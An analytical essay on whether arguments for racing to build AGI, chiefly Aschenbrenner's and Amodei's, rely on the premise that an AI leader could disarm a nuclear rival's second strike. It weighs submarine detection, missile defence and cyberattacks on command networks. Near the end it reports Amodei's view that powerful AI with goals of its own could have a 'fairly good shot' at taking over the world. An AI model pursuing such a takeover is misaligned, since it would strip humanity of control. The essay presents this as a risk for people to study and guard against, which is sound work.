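# The nuclear-disarmament premise in arguments for racing to build AGI first

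## What is nuclear deterrence, and how did it enter the debate about racing to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Since 2024 a number of writers have argued that the United States and its allies must build it before China does, because the first state to have it will gain military dominance over the others. A racing argument is any argument that a state should build AGI first because of what the first builder gains. China and Russia's nuclear weapons pose a problem for these arguments, because a country that can destroy its enemy's cities is hard to dominate, however far it falls behind in other technology. Some writers respond that the leader in AGI could take away a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate. This claim is the disarming premise, and judging it requires an understanding of how nuclear deterrence works.

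Deterrence means convincing an adversary that an action will fail or will do it more harm than good. States practised it long before 1945, but a state with only conventional weapons had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do its worst to the people behind it. Nuclear weapons let a state inflict that harm without defeating the army first. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Two states are mutually vulnerable when each can obliterate the other's major cities, regardless of who strikes first or who is winning on the battlefield. The resulting stalemate is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

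Fearon's example is North Korea, whose population is 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and whose economy is tiny beside either. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a great-power ally to survive a determined attack by another great power. Now its warheads are enough to deter one. The strategist Bernard Brodie anticipated this change in 1946, when he wrote, in a passage quoted in an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, that the military establishment had so far existed to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

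Nuclear deterrence protects what a state would plausibly risk annihilation for, above all its territory and its regime, but it protects lesser interests much less well. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence.

### What keeps a nuclear force alive

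To deter a nuclear attack, a country needs weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and still work. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after such a strike a second-strike capability. In the 1950s the journalist Richard Rovere imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, and concluded that attacking America would still be folly. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, answered in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets, which they probably would not, even from dispersed and sheltered bases.

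Submarines are the hardest part of such a force to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in a 2026 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. A searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so the searcher has to rely on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and it arrives distorted and mixed with the noise of shipping. The submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater. Winter-Levy said each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single submarine that survived an attack might be able to destroy the attacker's country.

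Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. Crews hide these mobile launchers under netting or bridges, or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. The launchers depend almost entirely on concealment for protection. Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that they are easy to destroy once an attacker has their accurate, current position.

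Silos, by contrast, are in known locations, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy a hardened one. Silo crews can also fire faster than any other part of the force. This speed matters because many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before the first one lands. A land-based missile takes a little under thirty minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Bombers can disperse, hide or stay in the air. The United States keeps submarines, silos and bombers so that a breakthrough against one leaves the other two, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

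Nuclear deterrence also depends on being able to send orders to the weapons. The American network for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 systems by Lalwani's count and more than 250 by the Modern War Institute's, including early-warning satellites, radars and command posts. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres down. Some have also planned for losing the network altogether. A British submarine carries a letter, which may contain the prime minister's instructions, for the commander to open if he or she concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to set off retaliation if its leadership was gone.

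There are, as Lalwani sets it out, three ways to defeat a second strike:

- destroy the weapons before they leave, in what strategists call a disarming or "splendid" first strike, which requires the position of every submarine and mobile launcher
- disable the command and communications network, so that the order to retaliate never arrives
- intercept the missiles that the victim launches.

An attacker who does better at one of these can do less well at the others. Pimpale observes that with better missile defence, a first strike can miss more weapons, and Winter-Levy points out that a cyberattack that only delays the order to retaliate could give the attacker time to hunt for launchers. But Fearon thinks an attack on the communications network alone would have only a temporary effect. Unless a physical attack or the overthrow of the government follows, the victim restores its communications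 and still has its weapons. These writers disagree about whether AI could make any of this feasible.

### How many surviving warheads are enough?

Strategists have argued for decades about how much a country would gain from a strike that destroyed most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. The dominant view among academics is that a few surviving warheads deter nearly as well as many. In Winter-Levy's example, an attack destroys 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons, but the other 10 percent would still devastate the United States, so "winning" the exchange would mean very little. The competing view, damage limitation, has long been US government policy. Its supporters see an enormous difference between losing two American cities and losing twenty. They want the United States to be able to hit an enemy's nuclear forces even if some warheads would still get through, and they expect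 this ability to make American threats to escalate more believable.

Believers in damage limitation and believers in MAD can judge the same strike very differently. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average three weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is only about 5 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need a success rate of roughly 99.965 percent per weapon. (Real failures would come in clumps, since one missed submarine saves every warhead on board.) A believer in damage limitation could call the 99 percent strike a triumph, while a believer in MAD would object that three surviving weapons could still destroy up to three of the attacker's cities.

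Glaser and Fetter argued in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016) that as China's nuclear arsenal grew, the United States should stop trying to preserve its ability to limit damage from a Chinese attack. They thought the effort was technologically infeasible, would not help deterrence, and would raise tensions and make nuclear escalation more likely in a crisis. Green and Long replied in *The Limits of Damage Limitation* (2017) that the capability was far more plausible in a long arms race than Glaser and Fetter allowed, and that it could make a vital contribution to American strategy.

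Better engineering estimates could settle only part of that disagreement, because what counts as unacceptable damage depends on the stakes and on the leader and, as Winter-Levy says, is very hard to define beforehand. The disarming premise therefore has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, no rival weapon gets through. In the weak version, so few get through that the attacker's government would accept the loss. The weak version could hold with less effective technology, but only if the government were much more willing to accept damage.

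### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

AI terms are defined more loosely than nuclear ones. OpenAI's charter, which Goldstein and Salib quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans" at most economically valuable tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define it as AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and they suggest it would perhaps be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

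Writers on racing often don't separate AGI from superintelligence. One reason is that AGI might lead to an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI that can do the work of AI researchers helps to build better AI, which then does the research better still. If this loop runs fast, superintelligence will come soon after AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* did much to start the debate, expects the gap to last about a year, according to a *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Fearon uses "AGI" for present-day AI, AGI and superintelligence alike, because people have predicted military revolutions from each and he wants his reply to cover them all.

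Treating AGI and superintelligence as interchangeable is convenient, but it skips a step. The most dramatic military claims are about superintelligence, while the race is supposedly to AGI. A lead in AGI becomes a lead in superintelligence only if an intelligence explosion happens and the rival does not catch up or steal the technology before the lead matters.

The winner of the race is supposed to gain a decisive military advantage, meaning it could defeat any rival, including a nuclear one, with losses it would accept. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) identify this as the assumption underlying the racing argument. They reason that if deterrence still works once superintelligence exists, then superintelligence has not conferred a decisive military advantage. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* makes a similar connection. He says a state has decisive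 strategic advantage when it can incapacitate all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without receiving "unacceptable damage in return". Applying this definition requires deciding how much damage is unacceptable, which raises the dispute over damage limitation.

The premise can also enter through a model's starting assumptions, where it is easier to miss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff by how large the prize must be in each before a player does better by moving first than by waiting. In the nuclear standoff, this threshold, V\*, rises in proportion to the harm from a catastrophe, D. It rises further as the chance of a successful first strike falls towards zero, so the prospect of a terrible war makes both sides hold back. In the AGI race, V\* does not depend on D, so a worse expected disaster does not make anyone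 slow down.

This bleak result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about the winner. The model assumes that a leader with an aligned AGI dominates the second mover in every domain, that the second mover's payoff is close to zero, and that no credible second strike exists. Anyone who thinks a Chinese or American submarine fleet would still be at sea and able to strike back the day after the other side built AGI has no reason to accept the comparison as it stands.

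### How the two debates met

Doubts about mutually assured destruction (MAD) are older than the AGI debate. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* recounts that two leading nuclear scholars warned in 2006 that the age of MAD was ending, and strongly reaffirmed that view in 2023. In 2024, people who expected AGI soon began to write about grand strategy. That June, Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage even against nuclear deterrents. In October, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI and use it to achieve military superiority. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

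Several replies appeared during 2025, making different objections. In March, Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, complained that discussions of military AGI generally left out nuclear deterrence. In July, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accepted in *Against racing to AGI* that AI might undermine MAD, for instance by revealing where submarines and missiles are, but treated this as a reason not to race. Fearon, in a September chapter that drew more directly on nuclear scholarship, argued that AGI was unlikely to end mutual vulnerability. Lalwani and Winter-Levy had already addressed the same question in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. They also expected deterrence to survive, but worried more about what a very sudden jump in AI might do.

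Serious work appeared on both sides in 2026. In February OpenAI published *AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, which made deterrence one of its three main subjects. The defence website SLDinfo describes a scenario from the paper in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the world has detection technology that nobody would have expected before the end of the century, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines has yet to make its first deployment. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows why the timing worries people, because navies build these submarines to stay hidden for decades. In June Pimpale argued that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike affordable. In October Rendall and colleagues reported the disagreement over first strikes without settling it, and argued against racing anyway, partly because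 even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to strike.

Goldstein and Salib pose a dilemma for the case for racing. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, it endangers international security whoever wins, because states will take extreme risks to keep their ability to retaliate. A defender of racing can reply that a state can gain a great deal without ruling the world, so the case for racing may not need the disarming premise. The defender can also reply that if somebody is going to break deterrence, it may matter very much who does.

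## How does the argument from a disarming strike to a race for AGI run?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the most explicit argument that somebody will break nuclear deterrence and that it should be the democracies. He wanted to change minds in Washington. A profile in Fortune (2025) likens the essay series to the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert the American elite to the Soviet threat.

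The argument starts with the claim that superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the smartest human, working day and night. If they worked on weapons, Aschenbrenner thinks, they would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He asks the reader to imagine twentieth-century armies going from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons.

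Robots would meanwhile take over physical labour, and robot factories would build more robot factories. He finds it plausible that the leader's economy would grow by tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, an economy grows almost fourteenfold in a decade. The leader would then have better weapons than its rivals and far more of them, including millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

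Aschenbrenner says it "seems likely" that the leader could pre-emptively destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. In his account, better sensors would find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines to sabotage the nuclear forces, and factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Technologies that are still unknown might also help, such as a way to deactivate all the nuclear weapons remotely.

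Aschenbrenner drops the hedge in the next paragraph, writing that it would "simply be no contest" and that the leader could obliterate a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". This is the strong version of the disarming premise, in which almost none of the rival's retaliation gets through. He gives it one paragraph and doesn't estimate how many submarines the sensors would miss. Specialists dispute whether any of it is feasible.

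### The argument in six premises

Aschenbrenner doesn't number his steps, but they can be put in order:

1. The first state to build AGI will soon have superintelligence, while its rivals still lack it.
2. A lead in superintelligence becomes overwhelming military superiority.
3. That superiority is enough to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces at little cost to the leader.
4. A rival that has lost its nuclear forces must submit to the leader.
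5. It would be intolerable for an authoritarian state to be the leader.
6. The democracies are more likely to be the leader if they race.

Therefore the democracies should race.

Premise 3 is the disarming premise. The first two premises could be true without it, since a country can have a superb air force and still fear an enemy's submarines. The last three are harder to defend without it.

Premise 4 would no longer apply to any nuclear state. China could refuse a demand that threatened its territory or its regime, however far behind it was in everything else. Aschenbrenner expects China to submit by accepting a deal once it knows it cannot win. But a state that can still destroy American cities has much less reason to accept whatever it is offered.

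Without the disarming premise, Premise 5 would lose about half its support. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence would conquer other countries and make himself impossible to remove at home, using obedient robot police, AI that watches every citizen for dissent and nearly perfect lie detectors. Only the fear of conquest depends on the disarming premise, because the United States has nuclear weapons too, and a Chinese government that wanted to impose its will on America would first have to deal with the American submarines. But an American victory in the race would not obviously prevent a permanent dictatorship in China. If the United States came first and could not disarm China, it would have no easy way to stop the Chinese government from building the same robot police a few years later.

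Premise 6 could still be true, but less would be at stake. Aschenbrenner says the race will decide whether freedom and democracy survive the next century. Without premise 3, the race would decide who is richer and who has better conventional forces. Those outcomes matter a great deal, but they justify taking fewer risks.

The premise of a disarming strike explains both how an American lead could settle the contest with China and why a Chinese lead would threaten America's survival.

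Aschenbrenner is more careful about premise 5 than his title suggests. He says his worry about dictators doesn't rest only on the view that "our values are better". He doesn't know what the right values are, and he trusts democracies because they can correct their mistakes. He also admits that he doesn't know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. But he concludes from its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong, that the risk is too great.

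The argument also needs the winner to control what it has built, an assumption the list leaves out. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, makes controllable AI one of three conditions on which Aschenbrenner's programme depends, along with rapid progress and decisive military stakes. Bauschard (2026), replying to Dario Amodei in *The Race to What?*, asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

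Bauschard also questions premise 2, asking how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination and why it should count for more than manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would supply the manufacturing too, through the robot factories. But factories take time to build, so the argument then depends on how long the lead lasts.

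### What do the Gulf War and Iran's attack on Israel show?

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war. Iraq, he writes, had the fourth-largest army in the world. It roughly matched or outnumbered the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, and had had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally need three to five times as many soldiers to dislodge such a force.

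| Aschenbrenner's figures | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 292 | 20,000–50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | over 3,000 |

He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and stresses how ordinary the technology was. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

This is good evidence that a moderate lead in technology can defeat an army of equal size, but much weaker evidence about nuclear weapons. The coalition won the tank battle decisively, losing about one tank for every hundred it destroyed. It could win even if some Iraqi tanks escaped, because an escaped tank might kill a few soldiers, whereas an escaped nuclear submarine might destroy the attacker's country.

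The coalition also had time to correct its mistakes. It bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the 100-hour ground war began, and could send another aircraft the next day if a bomb missed. A disarming strike on a country that launches on warning has to work in less than half an hour. The attacker also can't rehearse the strike on the real target, as Luisa Rodriguez notes in her summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, so its government would have to risk its own cities on a plan that nobody had ever tried.

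The aftermath also gives premise 4 little support. The coalition had limited aims and stopped short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years despite losing most of his tanks.

Aschenbrenner's other example is closer to the nuclear case because it involves missile defence. In 2024 Iran launched what he describes as 300 missiles (some were drones) at Israel, and Israeli, American and allied defences intercepted "99%" of them. He suggests that AI could improve missile defence in a similarly dramatic way.

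The Iranian weapons carried conventional explosives, so Israel could tolerate the three or so that got through. Suppose instead that a single submarine survives a disarming strike and fires 200 nuclear warheads, which Winter-Levy says is the most one can carry. If the defence has a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, two will land on average, and the chance of stopping all 200 is about 13 percent.

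A defender of Aschenbrenner could reasonably reply that the leader would use a strike and a missile defence together. Suppose the strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of a rival's 300 warheads, and the defence has a 99 percent chance of stopping each survivor. On average, 0.03 warheads would then land, and the chance that none lands is about 97 percent. But if the strike misses one fully loaded submarine, the defence has to stop 200 warheads, and the chance that none lands falls to 13 percent.

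The defender can also say that thousands of interceptors per missile would do far better than 99 percent. Perhaps they would, but that claim depends on factories that are still imaginary, and what happened over Israel in 2024 is very little evidence for it.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) drew a different lesson from a later conflict with Iran. He called it America's first taste of a new era, in which cheap drones and AI let smaller states fight more effectively than their size would suggest. He thinks the technological dominance on which the US military has long relied is waning. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because Scharre is describing technology that has spread, while Aschenbrenner's leader has something that nobody else has. But it does make it important to know how long the leader would be the only one to have it.

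### How long would the lead have to be?

Aschenbrenner's more cautious claim is that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The numbers are fairly consistent. If a century of military progress takes a decade, each year brings ten years' worth, so a lead of two or three years equals the 20 to 30 years that separated the two sides, though a lead of one year equals only about ten.

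For this to work, all military research has to run ten times faster, including testing at sea. The leader must also build what it invents before the rival catches up. For example, it would have to manufacture submarine detectors and spread them across an ocean before it could use them to find submarines.

He also claims that a lead of "mere months" could plausibly be decisive, and this cannot rest on the same reasoning. Six months at ten times the normal speed is worth five years of military technology, far less than the gap in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner relies here on a gap in intelligence instead. If the intelligence explosion is fast enough, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is substantially superhuman. The first superintelligences might then be enough by themselves, even before the leader deployed them widely. He imagines them

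- shutting down older militaries by hacking
- guiding small drone swarms that threaten to kill every opposing leader and official, and their families
- designing bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups, or for which only the attacker has a cure.

Of these, only the hacking would disarm an opponent. The drones and bioweapons would threaten people, and a government with working nuclear weapons could respond with a terrible threat. The claim about months therefore depends on a cyberattack defeating a nuclear force more or less unaided, and Fearon expects such an attack to have only a temporary effect.

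One of Aschenbrenner's footnotes is hard to reconcile with the claim. In it, he expects states to be tempted to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy gains "a sufficient physical advantage", such as impenetrable missile defence or drone swarms. If the leader is vulnerable until it has built those things, a superintelligence in a data centre is not yet decisive.

He can't easily fall back on the claim about years, because he also argues that China could stay close. In 2024 he thought China could already make good enough chips, though they would be somewhat more expensive to use. He argued that China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, so it might be able to outbuild the United States on the largest computing clusters. He also thought security at American labs was so poor that stealing their key algorithms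 would be trivial. If China stole a finished automated researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and finish first by taking less care.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the labs must protect their secrets, and he thinks a lead of about two years would then also leave time for safety work. Premise 6 is therefore conditional, since racing helps only if the winner can keep others from stealing what it builds. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that it makes no sense for America to let its labs advance the frontier until they can withstand attacks by a state. His example is a security startup that broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Dubach adds that the comparison with the Manhattan Project fails here, because a bomb requires uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which governments can control, while a thief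 can copy a stolen AI model without limit.

The closer China is, the more urgent the race seems, but the harder it is to believe that the winner would be years ahead. If the lead will probably be short, the argument depends on the claim that a lead of months could be enough, for which Aschenbrenner offers the least support. He also relies on that claim when he dismisses arms-control treaties as unstable.

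He acknowledges that "we don't know the limits of science" and that many frictions could slow things down, but he argues that a decisive advantage requires no "godlike advances". The Gulf War supports this claim for conventional forces, since better tank sights are not a godlike advance. Finding every submarine in an ocean at the same time, without a rehearsal, is much harder.

### How has the argument changed since 2024?

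Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, and his latest forecasts come from a letter to its investors dated 24 November 2026. He told them to expect full-on superintelligence in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. According to a Chinese account for Tencent, 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, he expects roughly three ordinary years' worth of AI progress in 2027, with a range of two to six. By the end of that year, automated systems could replace human AI researchers on a large scale. From 2028, AI would also speed up chip design and the construction of factories and data centres.

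These forecasts bear mainly on premise 1. If 2027 brings three years of progress, a six-month lead that year will equal eighteen months at the old pace. That is a large gap between two AI companies, but the forecasts don't establish whether it is large enough to shut down the armed forces of a nuclear power.

Aschenbrenner concedes in the letter that AI researchers can now write 50 times as much code but may be able to run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce computing power. He thinks such frictions will slow the acceleration without preventing it. They would probably be worse for weapons, because a navy testing a submarine detector needs ships, submarines and weeks at sea, while an AI lab short of chips can still run its experiments indoors.

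Other writers have kept Aschenbrenner's picture of accelerated military research but drawn more modest conclusions. OpenAI's February paper considers "a century of military science occurring every decade", almost exactly Aschenbrenner's rate, and uses it to discuss what governments should prepare for. The Modern War Institute essay accepts that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" that disables enemy command systems, but calls this only a possibility.

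*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* uses a Cold War counterfactual to explain why rapid military progress is worrying. If the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, America would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces. The Soviets would have been tempted to strike before America did. In reality, progress was slow enough for each side to protect its ability to retaliate, but automated military research might not leave enough time to do so.

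Pimpale offers the most concrete revision of the disarming premise, one that doesn't rely on mouse-sized drones or remote deactivation. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a lead in AI could then afford enough fairly familiar equipment to make a disarming strike realistic, while its rivals would struggle to build countermeasures quickly. The laggard only needs to keep a few weapons hidden and working, even if it can't match the leader's AI or factories. The leader's advantage is therefore decisive only if it can find those weapons faster than the laggard can hide them.

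## Does the plan for a democratic coalition to lead in AI rely on defeating nuclear deterrence?

Aschenbrenner says outright that the leader could destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons. Four months later, in October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a plan for winning the race that doesn't mention those weapons. The plan takes up a few paragraphs of an essay mostly about curing disease and ending poverty, and Amodei calls it his "current guess".

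Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, which he finds imprecise. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His proposal, the entente strategy, is that a coalition of democracies should have it first:

1. The coalition secures its supply chain for AI.
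2. It scales up its AI quickly.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
4. It uses the resulting lead, which may be only temporary, to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
5. It offers a share in the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries, in exchange for their support. This is the carrot.
6. It isolates its worst adversaries until they would do better to stop competing and take the same bargain.

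Amodei hopes that all this, if it works, will lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He says this will be very difficult to achieve.

Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. In *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"*, the writer Richard D. North (2025) calls that programme a damp squib and points out that the nuclear standoff continued. The Soviet Union went on building bombs, which makes the programme an awkward precedent for a plan to end a rivalry.

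### How much superiority would the coalition need?

"Robust military superiority" could include the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, or it could mean only subnuclear dominance, which is superiority in every other kind of power. Amodei doesn't say which he means, and the answer depends on what the coalition wants its superiority for.

If the coalition wants only to defend itself, subnuclear dominance is enough. Amodei wants democracies to be strong enough that autocracies cannot undermine, conquer or sabotage them. The United States already has nuclear weapons to deter conquest. Better drones and cyberdefences would help against lesser attacks and help allies that have no nuclear weapons. The coalition could have all of these without being able to find China's nuclear-armed submarines, which it would have to do to defeat China's nuclear deterrent.

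The coalition also wants its adversaries to give up. Amodei expects them to accept the bargain partly in order to "not fight a superior foe". As with the deal that Aschenbrenner expects China to accept, the threat would frighten a nuclear power much less than a country without nuclear weapons, so the coalition would have to rely more on the benefits it offers.

Amodei's third aim is to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries, and here he relies mostly on information. He imagines giving everyone access to AI services that dictators cannot block, including an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to overthrow the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. A government could not plausibly threaten nuclear war over a chatbot unless it thought the chatbot was about to bring it down. It might then, since the survival of the regime is one of the few things that nuclear weapons protect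 well. The coalition could still try this without first disarming any country.

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 is evidence that the plan doesn't need the disarming premise. The country had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but they didn't save it, because its troubles were political and economic. The word "eternal" is harder to defend without that premise, because Russia inherited the warheads, recovered, and invaded Ukraine, and the fear of nuclear war has helped to keep NATO's armies out of the fighting.

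To make a victory like the West's in 1991 last, the coalition would need a way to stop a defeated rival from recovering. Amodei hopes that prosperity, free information and a coalition that more and more countries want to join will do this. If they failed, the coalition could live with a hostile nuclear power, as the West did during the Cold War, or try to coerce it. Only coercion would require the premise that AI can defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent.

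### What happened to the RAND paper?

In a footnote, Amodei says that the entente strategy's name is the title of a "forthcoming paper from RAND" that sets out roughly the same plan. That paper would be the obvious place to look for a definition of military superiority, but web searches turn up no RAND paper with that title, and in September 2026 Amodei's footnote still listed it as forthcoming. RAND may have shelved the paper or published its contents under another name.

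RAND has published extensively on AGI strategy since then, and much of that work is more concerned with stability than with victory. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal strategies the United States could follow. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls for a global security architecture that keeps enough stability among competing powers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) states that its strategy is not for winning the race, and urges the United States to put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

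RAND's analysts write under their own names and can disagree with one another, so these papers don't show that RAND has rejected the entente. But they do mean that the case for the strategy depends on Amodei's few paragraphs and what he has written since.

### Is a small chance that deterrence fails enough?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a darker sequel published in January 2026, Amodei asks what would happen if one country's military controlled the country of geniuses and no other state had anything like it. He thinks that military would outsmart everyone else at every turn, as humans would in a war against mice. He fears above all that the Chinese Communist Party would use this advantage to build a global totalitarian dictatorship.

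This time he does consider nuclear weapons. A country facing conquest by a swarm of armed drones could threaten a nuclear response, and some people might trust that threat to protect them. Amodei replies that he is "not totally sure" the deterrent would work against a country of geniuses. He suggests that powerful AI might

- find and strike nuclear submarines
- influence the people who operate nuclear weapons
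- launch a cyberattack on the satellites that detect nuclear launches.

These methods would weaken deterrence to different degrees. Blinding the satellites mainly threatens missiles in silos, which may have to launch on warning. A submarine can retaliate hours or days later without any satellite warning. Influencing the operators would have to work on almost all of them, because one loyal submarine crew could still destroy many cities. Defeating deterrence would therefore depend mostly on finding the submarines.

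Amodei also suggests that an attacker could use AI surveillance and propaganda to take over a country without there being any moment when a nuclear response made sense, or might call the country's nuclear bluff. In either case, the attacker would get around the nuclear weapons without disabling them.

Amodei then grants that none of this may be feasible and that the deterrent may hold, "but it seems too high stakes to take a risk." Aschenbrenner's argument requires the disarming premise to be true, or at least likely, while Amodei's requires only a chance that it is true, because the outcome he fears is so bad and might be permanent. Evidence that a disarming strike is unlikely would therefore badly weaken Aschenbrenner's case but wouldn't by itself answer Amodei's.

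Amodei gives no figure for how large the chance has to be. He cannot reasonably mean that any chance at all is enough, because a government could then justify almost anything by imagining a way for its enemy to win.

This argument for racing also depends on more than the chance that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. China would have to get powerful AI first, become able to disarm the United States before the Americans caught up, and be willing to try. Racing would have to prevent this and avert more danger than it added.

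Amodei gives too little attention to the condition that China be willing to try. Suppose that experts in both countries think there is a 10 percent chance that a new system could find every American submarine. An American might find that alarming, but a Chinese leader who attacked on those odds would have a 90 percent chance of facing retaliation, so the same uncertainty should also restrain the attacker. The real danger is that the attacker becomes nearly certain its plan will work, which is a much more demanding condition than a 10 percent chance of success.

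Some danger remains. Leaders can be overconfident, and they might believe an AI about the submarines because it had been right about everything else. A leader who expected the other side to strike first might also accept terrible odds.

Amodei is less willing to act on a possibility elsewhere in the same essay. He supports fairly light regulation of AI companies for now and thinks much stronger measures should wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He also criticises people who predict that AI will inevitably seek power for mistaking "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. His worry about submarines also rests on a conceptual argument, and he offers no evidence that AI is getting better at finding them.

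He could fairly answer that he never claimed to have proof, and that measures with greater downsides should require stronger evidence. He thinks export controls on chips are simple and mostly work. A modest chance of catastrophe could justify denying China chips if doing so has few downsides, but it might not justify a crash programme to build superintelligence.

### What would precaution recommend?

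A lead over China can come from speeding up at home or from slowing China down. In 2024 Amodei wanted both, but by 2026 he put more weight on slowing China. He says that refusing to sell it chips, chipmaking tools and datacenters is perhaps the most important single action available. This would give the democracies a buffer of a few years, some of which they could use to build AI more carefully. His precautionary argument supports slowing China much better than it supports going as fast as possible. The argument also supports protecting submarines and command networks directly, which he recommends in a footnote, though he doubts it would be enough.

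Precaution also counts against racing. The first danger Amodei lists is that the country of geniuses might have goals of its own. If it tried to take over the world, he says, it would have a "fairly good shot" at succeeding. He admits that taking the time to prevent this is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states. If a chance of losing the nuclear deterrent is too great a risk, a lack of proof that humans will lose control of AI hardly makes that risk acceptable.

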